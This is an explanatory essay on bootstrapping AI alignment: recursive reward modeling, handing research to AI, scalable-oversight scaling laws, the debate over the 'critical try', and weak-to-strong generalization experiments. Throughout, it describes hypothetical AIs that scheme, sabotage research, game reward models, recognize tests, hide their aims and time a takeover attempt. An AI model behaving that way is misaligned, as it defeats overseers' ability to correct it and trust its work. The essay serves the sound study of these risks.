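*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the weaker model to help people evaluate work, rather than to produce answers to copy. A user rates an AI agent's behavior, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. The agent is then trained using the reward model's scores. To train a more capable agent, the user evaluates its behavior with help from the previous agent, which might summarize long outputs, check details or help interpret the new agent's internal workings.

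Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating every draft would take the user far too long, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and assesses how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistant by rating its work directly.

The method assumes that a reward model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. For example, finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception because judging the answer is as hard as giving it. In that case, a user can ask for an explanation and evaluate that.

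At every step, the assistant's job must be simpler and narrower than the new agent's. Together, the assistants must cover everything that matters, since the new agent may push any aspect they don't assess in an undesirable direction. The user must also keep giving feedback. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real score in the game fell sharply.

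The user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each step and relies more on earlier agents. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's small mistakes grow in the next, or whether developers can design the training to dampen them.

### Handing over the research

In a hand-off, the weaker models design training methods for their successors, run the experiments and judge the results.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes hand-off from an earlier milestone, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). An alignment MVP is AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts, though people may still be checking its work. Hand-off comes when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the quality or safety of the research. Carlsmith wants developers to aim for the MVP because it is probably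 much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. It cannot be harder, since an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify as an alignment MVP.

He sees three main ways to fail. People may be unable to evaluate the research, they may run out of time or other resources, or the AIs may be scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or withhold good ideas.

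Research is easiest to evaluate when researchers have a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Evaluation is harder but still manageable in ordinary experimental science, where people can test predictions. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as assessing a danger that nobody can test for yet. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing, and their record in similar fields, like philosophy and futurism, is weak.

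His plan is to automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory well, reach those results with the model's help.

Near the start of this plan, somebody still has to do the conceptual work of combining the experimental results into a safety case for the MVP. Carlsmith acknowledges this and is cautiously optimistic that people can do it without major conceptual advances. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried. They argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AIs doing alignment research could, even without scheming, produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, because much of that research consists of fuzzy tasks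 that are hard to supervise.

Mistakes are easier to recover from in research on making AI more capable than in alignment research. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* commented that companies can measure the success of capabilities research by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgment that may be wrong. Carlsmith similarly argues that a company may not get another chance after relying on a flawed safety case. So at every step of a hand-off, the AI researchers must be honest as well as capable, and someone other than them must be able to tell good work from bad.

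### Proof by induction, and its odds

Leike and colleagues compare the argument for their method to a proof by induction, which mathematicians use to prove a statement about every whole number. The comparison fits all three methods. People first establish that an initial model is trustworthy, then argue that a trustworthy model can produce or check a trustworthy successor if the gap in ability is small enough. If both claims hold, every model in the series is trustworthy.

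In mathematical induction, one proof covers every step, but each step in AI involves a new model with new abilities, so five successes don't prove that the sixth step will work. A trustworthy model must also judge the next model well and honestly, and it could fail at this even if it does all its ordinary work well.

Each step also has some chance of failing. If each step independently preserves alignment with probability 0.95, the probability that alignment survives ten steps is about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰), and after fourteen steps it is below one half. To be 99 percent confident that all ten steps preserve alignment, a developer would need each one to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. The developer could not establish that rate by counting past successes, because ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 steps without a failure.

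Error correction can greatly improve the odds. If checks catch and repair four out of five failures before the next step, a 5 percent failure rate per step falls to 1 percent, and the chance of getting through all ten steps is about 90 percent. Correction can also come a generation late. Suppose the failure rate stays at 5 percent, but a misaligned model has a 50 percent chance of being followed by an aligned one because people notice the problem and fix it. The chance that the current model is aligned then levels off at about 91 percent. But late correction helps only if the misaligned model has not already done irreversible harm or hidden the problem.

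Suppose instead that there is a 5 percent chance that all the generations share the same flaw, and otherwise nothing goes wrong. The whole series is then sound with probability 0.95, much better than 0.60. But if the flaw also prevents the models from noticing it in each other, checking within the series cannot raise that probability.

| Assumptions about ten steps | Chance that the final model is aligned |
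|---|---|
| Each step fails 5% of the time, with no correction | 60% |
| The same, but checks repair four in five failures before the next step | 90% |
| The same 5% failure rate, but a misaligned model has a 50% chance of an aligned successor | 91% |
| A 5% chance of one flaw shared by every model, and no other failures | 95% |
| The shared flaw, plus separate failures of which checks repair four in five | 86% |

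These percentages are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones, but shared flaws are a serious possibility. Leike and colleagues suggest that the agents in their method might share parameters or even be copies of one agent, so a checker could easily have the same flaws as the model it checks. Ariane 5's backup unit failed along with the active one because both ran the same software.

A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* proposes using a diverse population of AIs that are likely to break in different ways, so they can notice and repair each other's failures. This would help if the AIs were diverse, but models trained on similar data with similar methods may be less diverse than they appear. The commenter also considers an AI that does its ordinary tasks safely and plans to defect only when it builds its successor, and hopes that people could detect such a thought.

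### More steps or fewer

Smaller steps should each be safer, but more of them are needed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when taking more, smaller steps is worthwhile. They treat each step as a game between a trusted overseer and a stronger model that tries to evade it, and the overseer has to win every game in the series. If the stronger model's rating for the game is *d* points higher, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), the formula used for chess ratings.

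The best number of steps depends on who would win if both sides were equally capable. Suppose that the final model is 800 points more capable than the one people already trust, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either side. The formula then gives these chances of winning every game:

| Number of steps | Overseer has an 800-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage at equal ability |
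|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | Less than 0.01% |

Intermediate models help a lot when checking is inherently easier than evading the check, though even then there can be too many. When evasion is as easy as checking, adding steps makes oversight less likely to succeed, because the overseer has to win more games without much better odds in each. The case for intermediate models therefore depends heavily on the assumption that evaluation is easier than production.

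Engels and colleagues then estimated the skills of real models from four games. With a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for judging debates, 13.5 percent for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden enemy), 10.0 percent for finding deliberate flaws in code and 9.4 percent for stopping a simulated escape. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

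These estimates come from simple games in which the researchers instructed models to play the adversary. They tested single steps and multiplied the results, and they acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce errors. But the figures are low enough that a developer should probably measure how well a checker works before adding it to a chain.

### The assumption that gaps stay small

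All three methods need successors that are only a little more capable than the models that check them. Google DeepMind's safety plan makes a similar assumption, approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues use it to justify testing their methods on each generation and correcting any assumptions that prove wrong. They also use it to justify preparing only for abilities that might plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and leaving much more capable AI for later. For example, they can strengthen their sealed test environments before a model becomes able to copy itself out of one.

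Alignment methods that depend on a series of models can tolerate a sudden improvement if it affects only a narrow skill and does not take a model from complete inability to reliable success, and if such surprises are rare enough to deal with.

Their evidence is fairly good for overall capability. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct on a task in one generation. One was GPT-3 on mathematical word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in training compute. Average scores across many tasks are more predictable, but one analysis they cite was still off by up to 20 percentage points when predicting the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. An error that large could affect a decision about whether an old model can still check a new one.

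The assumption is also about models' capabilities, while the induction requires alignment to carry over from one model to the next. Models' capabilities might improve smoothly until one could recognize most tests, and its behavior might then change abruptly. Bridges also changed gradually in length and weight before Tacoma Narrows, while a danger that engineers weren't measuring grew.

The assumption also does not guarantee much time between generations, since AI may speed up the research. Shah and colleagues expect safety work to keep up because AI will do more of that too. But developers would then rely on the AI systems doing the research to keep the steps manageable, even though one purpose of small steps is to make those systems trustworthy.

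### Clymer's case for a slightly better successor

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, makes the most direct argument for bootstrapping in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his account, people align an AI about as capable as they are, that AI aligns a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so no AI has to align something vastly smarter than itself. He argues that alignment need not get much harder along the way, because each generation can put more work into oversight than the last.

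The first AI would not need to be trustworthy with unlimited power either. Clymer imagines agents that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take human experts 12 months. Developers would ask them to build an agent that can be trusted with 24-month projects. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade one 24-month agent, and they could test it on problems whose answers they already had, such as forecasting questions about past events that were missing from its training data. Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partly aligned AI builds better-aligned AI.

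Some readers thought Clymer had assumed the hardest part. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and that checking alignment research is harder than checking code. Clymer answered by imagining superintelligences that build vast structures around stars. People could not oversee that work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could, and a still weaker one could have overseen that superintelligence, and so on back to a system not much smarter than people.

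This reply shows why people need not understand the last model's work themselves. But it still depends heavily on the first model, and every later step has to succeed. Clymer concedes that AIs might already be scheming by the time they can do hard research, but he considers this uncertain and objects mainly to Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that it will go badly.

They also disagree about how much intelligence the research requires. Yudkowsky and Soares think only an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses could solve the problem, and that nobody could trust such an AI until the problem was solved. Clymer thinks thousands of agents doing year-long projects might be enough. If he is wrong, developers would have to take a much larger first step, and the argument for small gaps would not apply to that step.

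### Objections from Dickens and Barak

In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), Michael Dickens objects to the whole strategy. He argues that companies that plan to use AI to solve alignment are admitting that they cannot solve it themselves. In his view, they are therefore proposing to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a method that nobody has ever used, and everyone could die if it fails.

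Carlsmith's essay partly answers the objection that using AI for alignment research is an admission of defeat. People also plan to use AI for cancer research and for making AI more capable, and few regard those plans that way. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* adds that automation is a response to a shortage of time, because human alignment researchers will be too slow to keep up if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems. The commenter thinks that pausing for even a few years at roughly human-level AI would improve the odds enormously, but does not expect it to happen.

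These replies make a good case for using AI in alignment research, but they give no reason to expect it to succeed. Dickens is right that an untested method applied to a problem of unknown difficulty doesn't justify high confidence. Whether it is worth trying depends on the alternatives. The case for relying on bootstrapping would be much weaker if companies could stop before building superintelligence than if they were going to build it anyway.

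In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that developers will be able to build an expert AI scientist, have it solve alignment and only then deploy powerful AI. AI abilities improve unevenly and many companies are competing, so he expects AI to be in use throughout society, including where it could do great harm, before anyone has a superhuman safety researcher.

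Barak also expects safety to need many layers of protection, which take time to install, rather than one brilliant insight that an AI scientist could discover. His example is MD5, a method for verifying digital data. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. He would always devote a fixed, sufficiently large share of computing power to safety instead of planning a special period for it.

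Carlsmith wants automated researchers to do a huge amount of ordinary experimental work, so his plan does not depend on a single insight. He agrees that time could run out, and argues that companies would still need to limit how fast they make AI more capable. Barak's objection therefore applies mostly to plans that depend on a quiet interval between building AI researchers and deploying powerful AI.

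Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, which would make lessons from current models relevant. He also doubts that safety methods showing no sign of working now will work later. He rejects a sudden hand-off partly because he thinks alignment work should happen throughout the series of models.

### When an intermediate model is missing, brief or different

Iterated amplification is the least exposed to a skipped model, because the model learns by copying a system only modestly smarter than itself. Developers could still create a large gap by adding other training that took the model well beyond the amplified system, which could then no longer check it. Brief intermediate models are normal in this method, but if each lasts only moments, people can't study it, and a fault can pass into the next round before anyone sees it. If the method includes regular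 inspections, training has to wait for the results. A successor that works differently also complicates inspection. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to find its own ways of solving problems, so its reasoning might be unsound even if every step the person took was sound.

Recursive reward modeling uses earlier agents to help a user evaluate the next one, so skipping an agent leaves the user with an assistant trained for easier work. For example, a user with only a grammar checker would struggle to evaluate a long novel, and the agent writing it could learn to exploit whatever the user and the checker both miss. If the assistant has existed only briefly, the user has had little time to discover where its judgments are wrong. If the new agent does a different kind of work, the assistant may summarize the results fluently but leave out what matters, because it wasn't trained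 on work of that kind.

Handing alignment research to AIs suffers most if the series of models skips the human-level stage. Carlsmith's optimism about evaluating research covers work at the level of top human experts, which people have some experience judging, but not work far beyond it. If the human-level stage is too short, even trustworthy AIs may not finish the research in time. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rush through alignment research while AI capabilities are growing explosively.

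A new kind of model would also remove one of his reasons for trusting the first AI researchers. He thinks that current models are probably not scheming, and that the first models able to automate research may not scheme either if developers build them in much the same way. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach if a new paradigm replaced current methods. Developers could still study the new kind of model directly, as Carlsmith suggests for superintelligence, as long as it could not immediately take control.

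## The argument that the decisive test cannot be rehearsed

Developers can study a model safely only as long as it could not take control if it tried. Yudkowsky and Soares build their main argument on this limit. They divide AI development into the periods before and after an AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist correction. Alignment has to hold in the second period, even though all the safe testing happens in the first. Yudkowsky made this argument in a widely read 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, and developed it with Soares in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He returned to it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.

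The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Developers can safely test only AI that could not take over, because a failed test of any other AI could be fatal.
2. At some point, someone will run an AI that could take over. If it is misaligned, nobody will get to correct the mistake.
3. An AI that could take over differs in important ways from one that could not.
4. So developers will have to rely on lessons that nobody has tested across that difference.
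5. Nobody understands AI well enough to make such lessons reliable.
6. So the first attempt will probably fail.

Steps 1 and 2 describe a critical try, and most people in this debate accept them. Step 4 follows if the difference in step 3 is real, but it supports only a modest conclusion. People often rely on lessons they haven't tested in exactly the conditions that matter, and they are often right. The pessimistic conclusion also requires step 5, and most of the disagreement is about steps 3 and 5.

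### What changes when an AI could win

Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. A cautious person might first test Bob by making him mock dictator of a town. But abusing mock power while the townspeople can still beat him up is a very different choice from ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Bob could behave differently in the two jobs without changing as a person, because he knows what he can get away with in each.

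An AI would also change as it became more capable. Researchers might use a theory of how models think to put a model into the state it would be in if it really could take over, but they would still be relying on the theory to conclude that the two states were alike. If the AI then built smarter successors, the theory would also have to predict how their thinking differed from the original's. Researchers could instead convince a weak model that it has a weapon and train it not to use the weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that hearing about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail.

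Yudkowsky's 2022 list adds an argument about the order in which problems appear. One expected problem is that a model changes its outward behavior to look more aligned. If we know nothing else and guess that this problem comes about halfway through the sequence, about half the problems will first appear after models have started doing this. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. This would be enough only if they predicted every problem that matters, produced each one in a realistic form, and found solutions that still work on the stronger AI.

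The argument does not require a sudden jump in ability. However gradually AI improves, there will be a first time that a takeover attempt would succeed. Yudkowsky points out that a spacecraft travels to Mars continuously and can still fail on the way.

### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay illustrates the argument with two NASA missions and a war. One of the missions was the Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years and could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to manage its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Yudkowsky argues that being able to repair a machine remotely does not guarantee that mistakes can be fixed, because a mistake may break the channel used for repairs. AI developers rely on similar channels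 when they monitor, retrain or shut down a model.

Viking is better evidence about repair channels than about first attempts. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it succeeded. NASA had planned for the lander to work for only 90 days, so the mission had far exceeded its goals by the time of the faulty update.

Mars Observer fits the argument better. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The leading explanation is that valves leaked during the journey, propellant vapor built up in the lines, and fuel and oxidizer then reacted and burst them. Yudkowsky places the explosion at an engine restart. NASA's investigators thought the lines probably burst slightly earlier, while the spacecraft was pressurizing its tanks for the engine burn. Controllers had switched off the transmitter for that step, so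 the investigators had no data from the failure and could identify only a most probable cause.

NASA understood the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test hardware in vacuum chambers. But no chamber on Earth reproduces eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. Ground tests of the Saturn V's igniter line had a similar gap, because frost protected the line in every firing. The investigators also criticized the project for relying on equipment proven on satellites in Earth orbit, which had very different missions. Mars Observer is therefore a good example of results from earlier tests and missions failing to carry over, even with a strong theory. However, NASA was able to build another Mars orbiter afterward.

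France had only one chance at the war it lost to Germany in 1940, although its soldiers could learn from the many separate fights within it. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, using the lessons of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross it. The Germans crossed quickly, and France fell.

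A commenter on the essay replied that Germany also had only one chance and that its plan worked. Having one try makes failure permanent, but the chance of failure depends on how hard the task is and how well people have prepared.

### Why more tries may not help

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a separate argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. This method fails if they can't see what goes wrong, even if the system is weak and they can safely test it as many times as they like.

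Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They will probably fix some errors, but they will also make the software fail silently, so the remaining problems will be harder to find. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, has the same flaw. It rewards good answers, but it also rewards bad answers whose faults people overlook, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

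People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the owner publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Tests of the generator would not reveal that danger, because nothing is malfunctioning. In a real case, leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but the harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use.

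An AI could warn people about such dangers, but they might be unable to check the warning. Wentworth compares these people to a medieval lord who hears that a strange powder will explode. To check the claim, the lord would have to learn a lot of chemistry or mix the powder and see whether it explodes.

For some goals, success and failure can look the same. A campaigner can use trial and error to find which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because Bob may be just as satisfied if the campaigner has manipulated him. Wentworth takes this example from Paul Christiano and thinks it shows the main reason iteration will probably fail for alignment.

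A company with these problems could waste a thousand chances. Wentworth's argument therefore challenges anyone who thinks alignment would be manageable if people could retry. It also gives developers something to work on, since a better way of noticing failures would make every test more informative.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms wants to build AI that is corrigible, meaning it helps people correct it. He agrees with Wentworth that iterating toward this would probably fail, but he doesn't think anyone can know that it would. He imagines a very careful team working with an AI equivalent to a thousand fast, brilliant people. The team reads the AI's written reasoning, examines its internal activity and controls how many copies run.

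Harms guesses that a sudden jump in ability has a 25 percent chance of ruining the project, deception a 50 percent chance, and confusion about what corrigibility means a 70 percent chance. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. The figures are only intuitions, but they show that someone can take all of Wentworth's problems seriously without thinking the project is certain to fail.

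In the comments, Wentworth objected that training a model to produce corrigible-looking output puts no direct pressure on how it thinks. A model might learn to write convincing reports about searching its own mind for problems without doing the search. Harms compared such training to teaching algebra, where each harder question a student answers alone is further, though never conclusive, evidence that the student understands. The comparison works well for ability, because a correct answer to a new problem is hard to fake, but less well for motives. As an imaginary critic in Harms's own dialogue points out, a student who loves algebra and one who wants a reward may give identical answers.

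### How much people can learn beforehand

Christiano accepts that people have to get the first critical try right. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that Yudkowsky often treats this as meaning that people can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding AI that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. They can make progress on all of these by experiment.

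Christiano thinks the larger difficulty is institutional, because companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He also concedes that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification.

He also partly rejects step 3. Developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't have to train it at a low level of intelligence and then rely on that training after a huge leap. Christiano thinks researchers can also study in advance how models hide their problems. Solving this would let researchers see and study the other problems, which hardly matter if this one remains unsolved.

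This is a good answer to the claim that half the problems will be invisible, provided researchers can tell whether they have solved the first problem. Training that taught a model to deceive more skillfully could produce the same test results as training that made it honest. Continuous training narrows the gap in ability between one test and the next, but people would still have to trust the model the first time it could win against them.

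Carlsmith also thinks that people can learn before a critical try, and adds that developers might even catch an AI trying to take over, and learn from the failed attempt.

Barak, who was also working on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks such warnings are very likely. In an online exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he rewrote the story of Bob. In his version, many generations of Bob rise from intern to senior employee, then perhaps to mayor of a town and governor of a province. The danger would stay hidden only if every Bob concealed its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects failures to grow visibly larger. He thinks that if the story ends badly, it will be because people missed many chances to prevent it.

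Another participant described how the warnings might not come. Suppose an AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it estimates that chance at 23 percent. It behaves well for 22 days and tries to take over on day 23. If developers could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would act on day 18 instead, when its real chance was 18 percent. The developers would then probably survive and learn something. Nobody knows whether a real AI would have such a threshold or what it would be, but the example shows how a smooth increase in ability could produce an abrupt change in behavior.

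Barak replied that many copies, from several companies, would be running at once, so developers would probably catch some of them even if they all calculated correctly. This seems right if the copies act separately and take risks, but much less so if they are willing to wait for one another or for a stronger successor.

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's coauthors on iterated amplification, questions whether the difference between the two situations matters. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. Shlegeris grants that an AI able to take over is in a new situation, but he thinks such an abstract argument can't show that its alignment is likely to fail there.

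One objection is that a machine has nothing to gain by breaking down in Australia, while a misaligned AI has something to gain by behaving well until it can take over. But this applies only to an AI that is already misaligned, since an aligned AI would have no such reason to change its behavior. The opportunity to take over doesn't by itself make an AI misaligned, but it does make earlier good behavior weak evidence of alignment, because both kinds of AI would behave well beforehand.

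### The 2026 exchange

Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay argued at length about whether critics had misunderstood him. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, collected earlier statements by Christiano, Carlsmith, Shlegeris and Sam Marks, another alignment researcher. He thought all of the statements misrepresented the essay's central point to some degree. Yudkowsky argues that people won't learn enough from weaker AI, though he doesn't deny that they can learn from it.

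Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris on controlling AI that may be misaligned, replied that the critics already accepted that there would be a critical try. He said the open question was how much would carry over to it.

Marks agreed. In his view, each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and preparation with weaker models can change that probability substantially. People can use weaker models to study alignment, do useful research and strengthen the world's defenses. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker models are to the stronger ones. He thinks forecasts that leave out this preparation will be substantially worse.

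One defender of Yudkowsky replied by analogy that if someone asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, it doesn't help to point out that selling paintings brings in money. This is fair, but pessimists also need to estimate the rent and the sales. Yudkowsky argues that the change from safe AI to superintelligence is far larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. This is plausible and gives a reason to expect test results to carry over poorly, but it doesn't measure how poorly.

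Greenblatt also pointed out that the critical try could mean the whole process of handing safety research to AIs, the first moment when AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the creation of a superintelligence by the AIs doing that research. Which of these it is affects how far lessons from weaker AIs have to generalize. The first AIs that could win by conspiring may be only somewhat more capable than the AIs people have already studied, while a superintelligence would be much more capable.

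Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tried to combine the two sides by treating being first as a matter of degree. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts safely to a space station, the eleventh flight is barely a first try, even with a new crew. He expects the critical AI to differ from its predecessors much more than that flight would. Its developers may have changed several parts of its training at once, and it may realize that it is now running the company's research. It will also encounter new ideas and arguments, so even an AI that had never planned to deceive anyone might change its mind about what to do.

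Kokotajlo guesses that people would succeed at a single critical try about two times in three if nothing else made it harder. But he expects several tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If the odds were the same each time and the results were independent, people would get through two tries 44 percent of the time and three 30 percent of the time. After accounting for poor understanding, company secrecy and competition, he puts the chance that companies' current plans fail at 80 or 90 percent. He says competition matters even more than the other problems. His pessimism therefore depends heavily on how companies behave, which people could change.

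### Making each step smaller

Some tasks give people one chance but still allow them to practice. If astronomers found an asteroid many years before it would hit Earth, engineers could first try to deflect harmless asteroids. The attempt on the dangerous one would still be critical, but engineers would have tried something similar before.

This suggests a third view, that people can partly control how large the untested difference is. Every technical plan for aligning superintelligence involves a step that cannot be fully tested in advance. That includes purely theoretical plans, because theorists have learned everything they know in a world without superintelligence. The sensible aim is then to make the untested difference smaller and failures easier to survive. Wentworth distinguishes futures in which iteration works from those in which it fails, but developers can influence which kind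 they get.

Developers can make it more likely that lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. For example, they can build a theory that predicts how the next model will behave, check it against each new model, and trust it only once it has a good record. They can also keep the gap between models small, training a slightly stronger one only after they have shown that the current one is aligned and understand why. Working slowly helps with both because it gives people more time to find out what went wrong.

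Kokotajlo describes two ways to make the first critical try less dangerous. Realistic tests that an AI cannot recognize as tests would make it less of a first try. Backup systems, monitoring and rewards for cooperative AIs would make it less critical, because one failure would be less likely to end in a takeover.

Small steps reduce the danger only if an earlier step can reveal it. Another commenter gave the example of a nuclear weapon that might ignite the atmosphere. If people are worried about a certain explosive yield, it doesn't help to test a tenth of that yield and then a fifth, because both tests could be harmless even if the full yield would ignite the atmosphere. Deception by AI could be like this if weaker models never try it, or if they succeed whenever they do. Earlier steps would be more likely to reveal it if models start trying to deceive before they are good at it, which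 Marks thinks may happen.

Measures that limit the damage from a failure also have to keep working during that failure. Just as Viking's engineers needed a working antenna to send updates, developers can stop a misaligned AI only while it hasn't disabled their means of stopping it.

For small steps to be useful, companies must also be willing to stop between them and act on what they find. When a reader asked whether tools for looking inside models could help, Kokotajlo answered that they could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one by catching it early. Someone else replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up.

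### Where AI is unlike a rocket

Comparing AI to rockets can make AI look easier to test than it is, because a rocket cannot detect that it is being tested. Kokotajlo imagines a space capsule whose software has a setting that is switched to "test" on every flight without live astronauts. The setting affects many other calculations, and the engineers can't read the code. They would not know how the capsule would behave with a crew, however many times it flew without one.

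*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes an exercise that helps show when partial tests work. A ball rolls down a flexible toy ramp and flies off the end, and participants have one chance to place a cup where it will land. They may release the ball beforehand as long as they stop it at the bottom of the ramp. Only about 5 to 15 percent of people succeed, and half of those are lucky. Many try to calculate the ball's speed from theory, which is hard because the ramp bends. Of the roughly four people who measured the speed from a video, about half succeeded.

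The successful participants measured the ball's speed at the bottom of the ramp and used simple physics for the rest, so they didn't need a theory of the ball's complicated motion down the ramp. This worked because stopping the ball at the bottom doesn't change how fast it gets there. AI researchers have no equally simple theory for the part they can't test, and a model may behave differently if it predicts that people will stop it.

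In other ways, AI is easier to test than a rocket. Developers can save a model, copy it and run it thousands of times in the same situation, changing one detail at a time. NASA couldn't do that with Mars Observer, and had no wreckage to examine. Developers can also release an exact copy of the model they tested, whereas a small difference between two Saturn Vs turned a minor vibration into a serious one. Researchers can inspect some of what happens inside a model. Harms also suggests isolating a few copies or slowing them down so that people can keep up.

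These advantages are large for faults that appear in testing but smaller for a model that recognizes tests, since a thousand identical copies may all recognize the same one. Inspecting a model's internal activity could help more because it doesn't require the model to misbehave while being observed, but researchers would need to know which activity indicates a dangerous intention.

Yudkowsky compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked and little idea why. In a footnote, he offers a politer comparison to metallurgists, who for centuries made useful alloys without understanding the crystal structures that gave metals their strength. Metallurgists could learn how well a recipe worked on a new alloy by trying it. AI researchers can similarly try a method on a stronger model, as long as that model is still safe to test.

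## Experiments on whether results carry from weaker to stronger models

Researchers have tested directly whether results carry over by trying methods on weaker models and then on stronger ones. In every experiment so far, people could have corrected the stronger model's failure, so none tests whether results carry over to a critical try, in which failure can't be corrected.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

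Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people might supervise a model more capable than they are, using a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. If the large model simply copied the small model, it would do no better. But the large model might already have learned a lot about the task in pretraining and need the labels only to identify the task. It could then outperform the small model, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

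Burns and colleagues also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. They then calculated how much of the performance gap the student had recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, and the large model gets 90 percent right after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 percent right after training on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or 0.5 of the gap. A result of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. Other researchers have since adopted the same procedure, according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

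The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the share to nearly 80% |
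| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when the gap was small | Passing the labels through two models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The third task is what a reward model does, so it is the closest to actual alignment work. Weak supervision also did worst on it. The confidence reward has a drawback for alignment because it encourages a model to keep its own answer when its supervisor disagrees. This helps if the supervisor is mistaken but could be dangerous if the model has bad aims.

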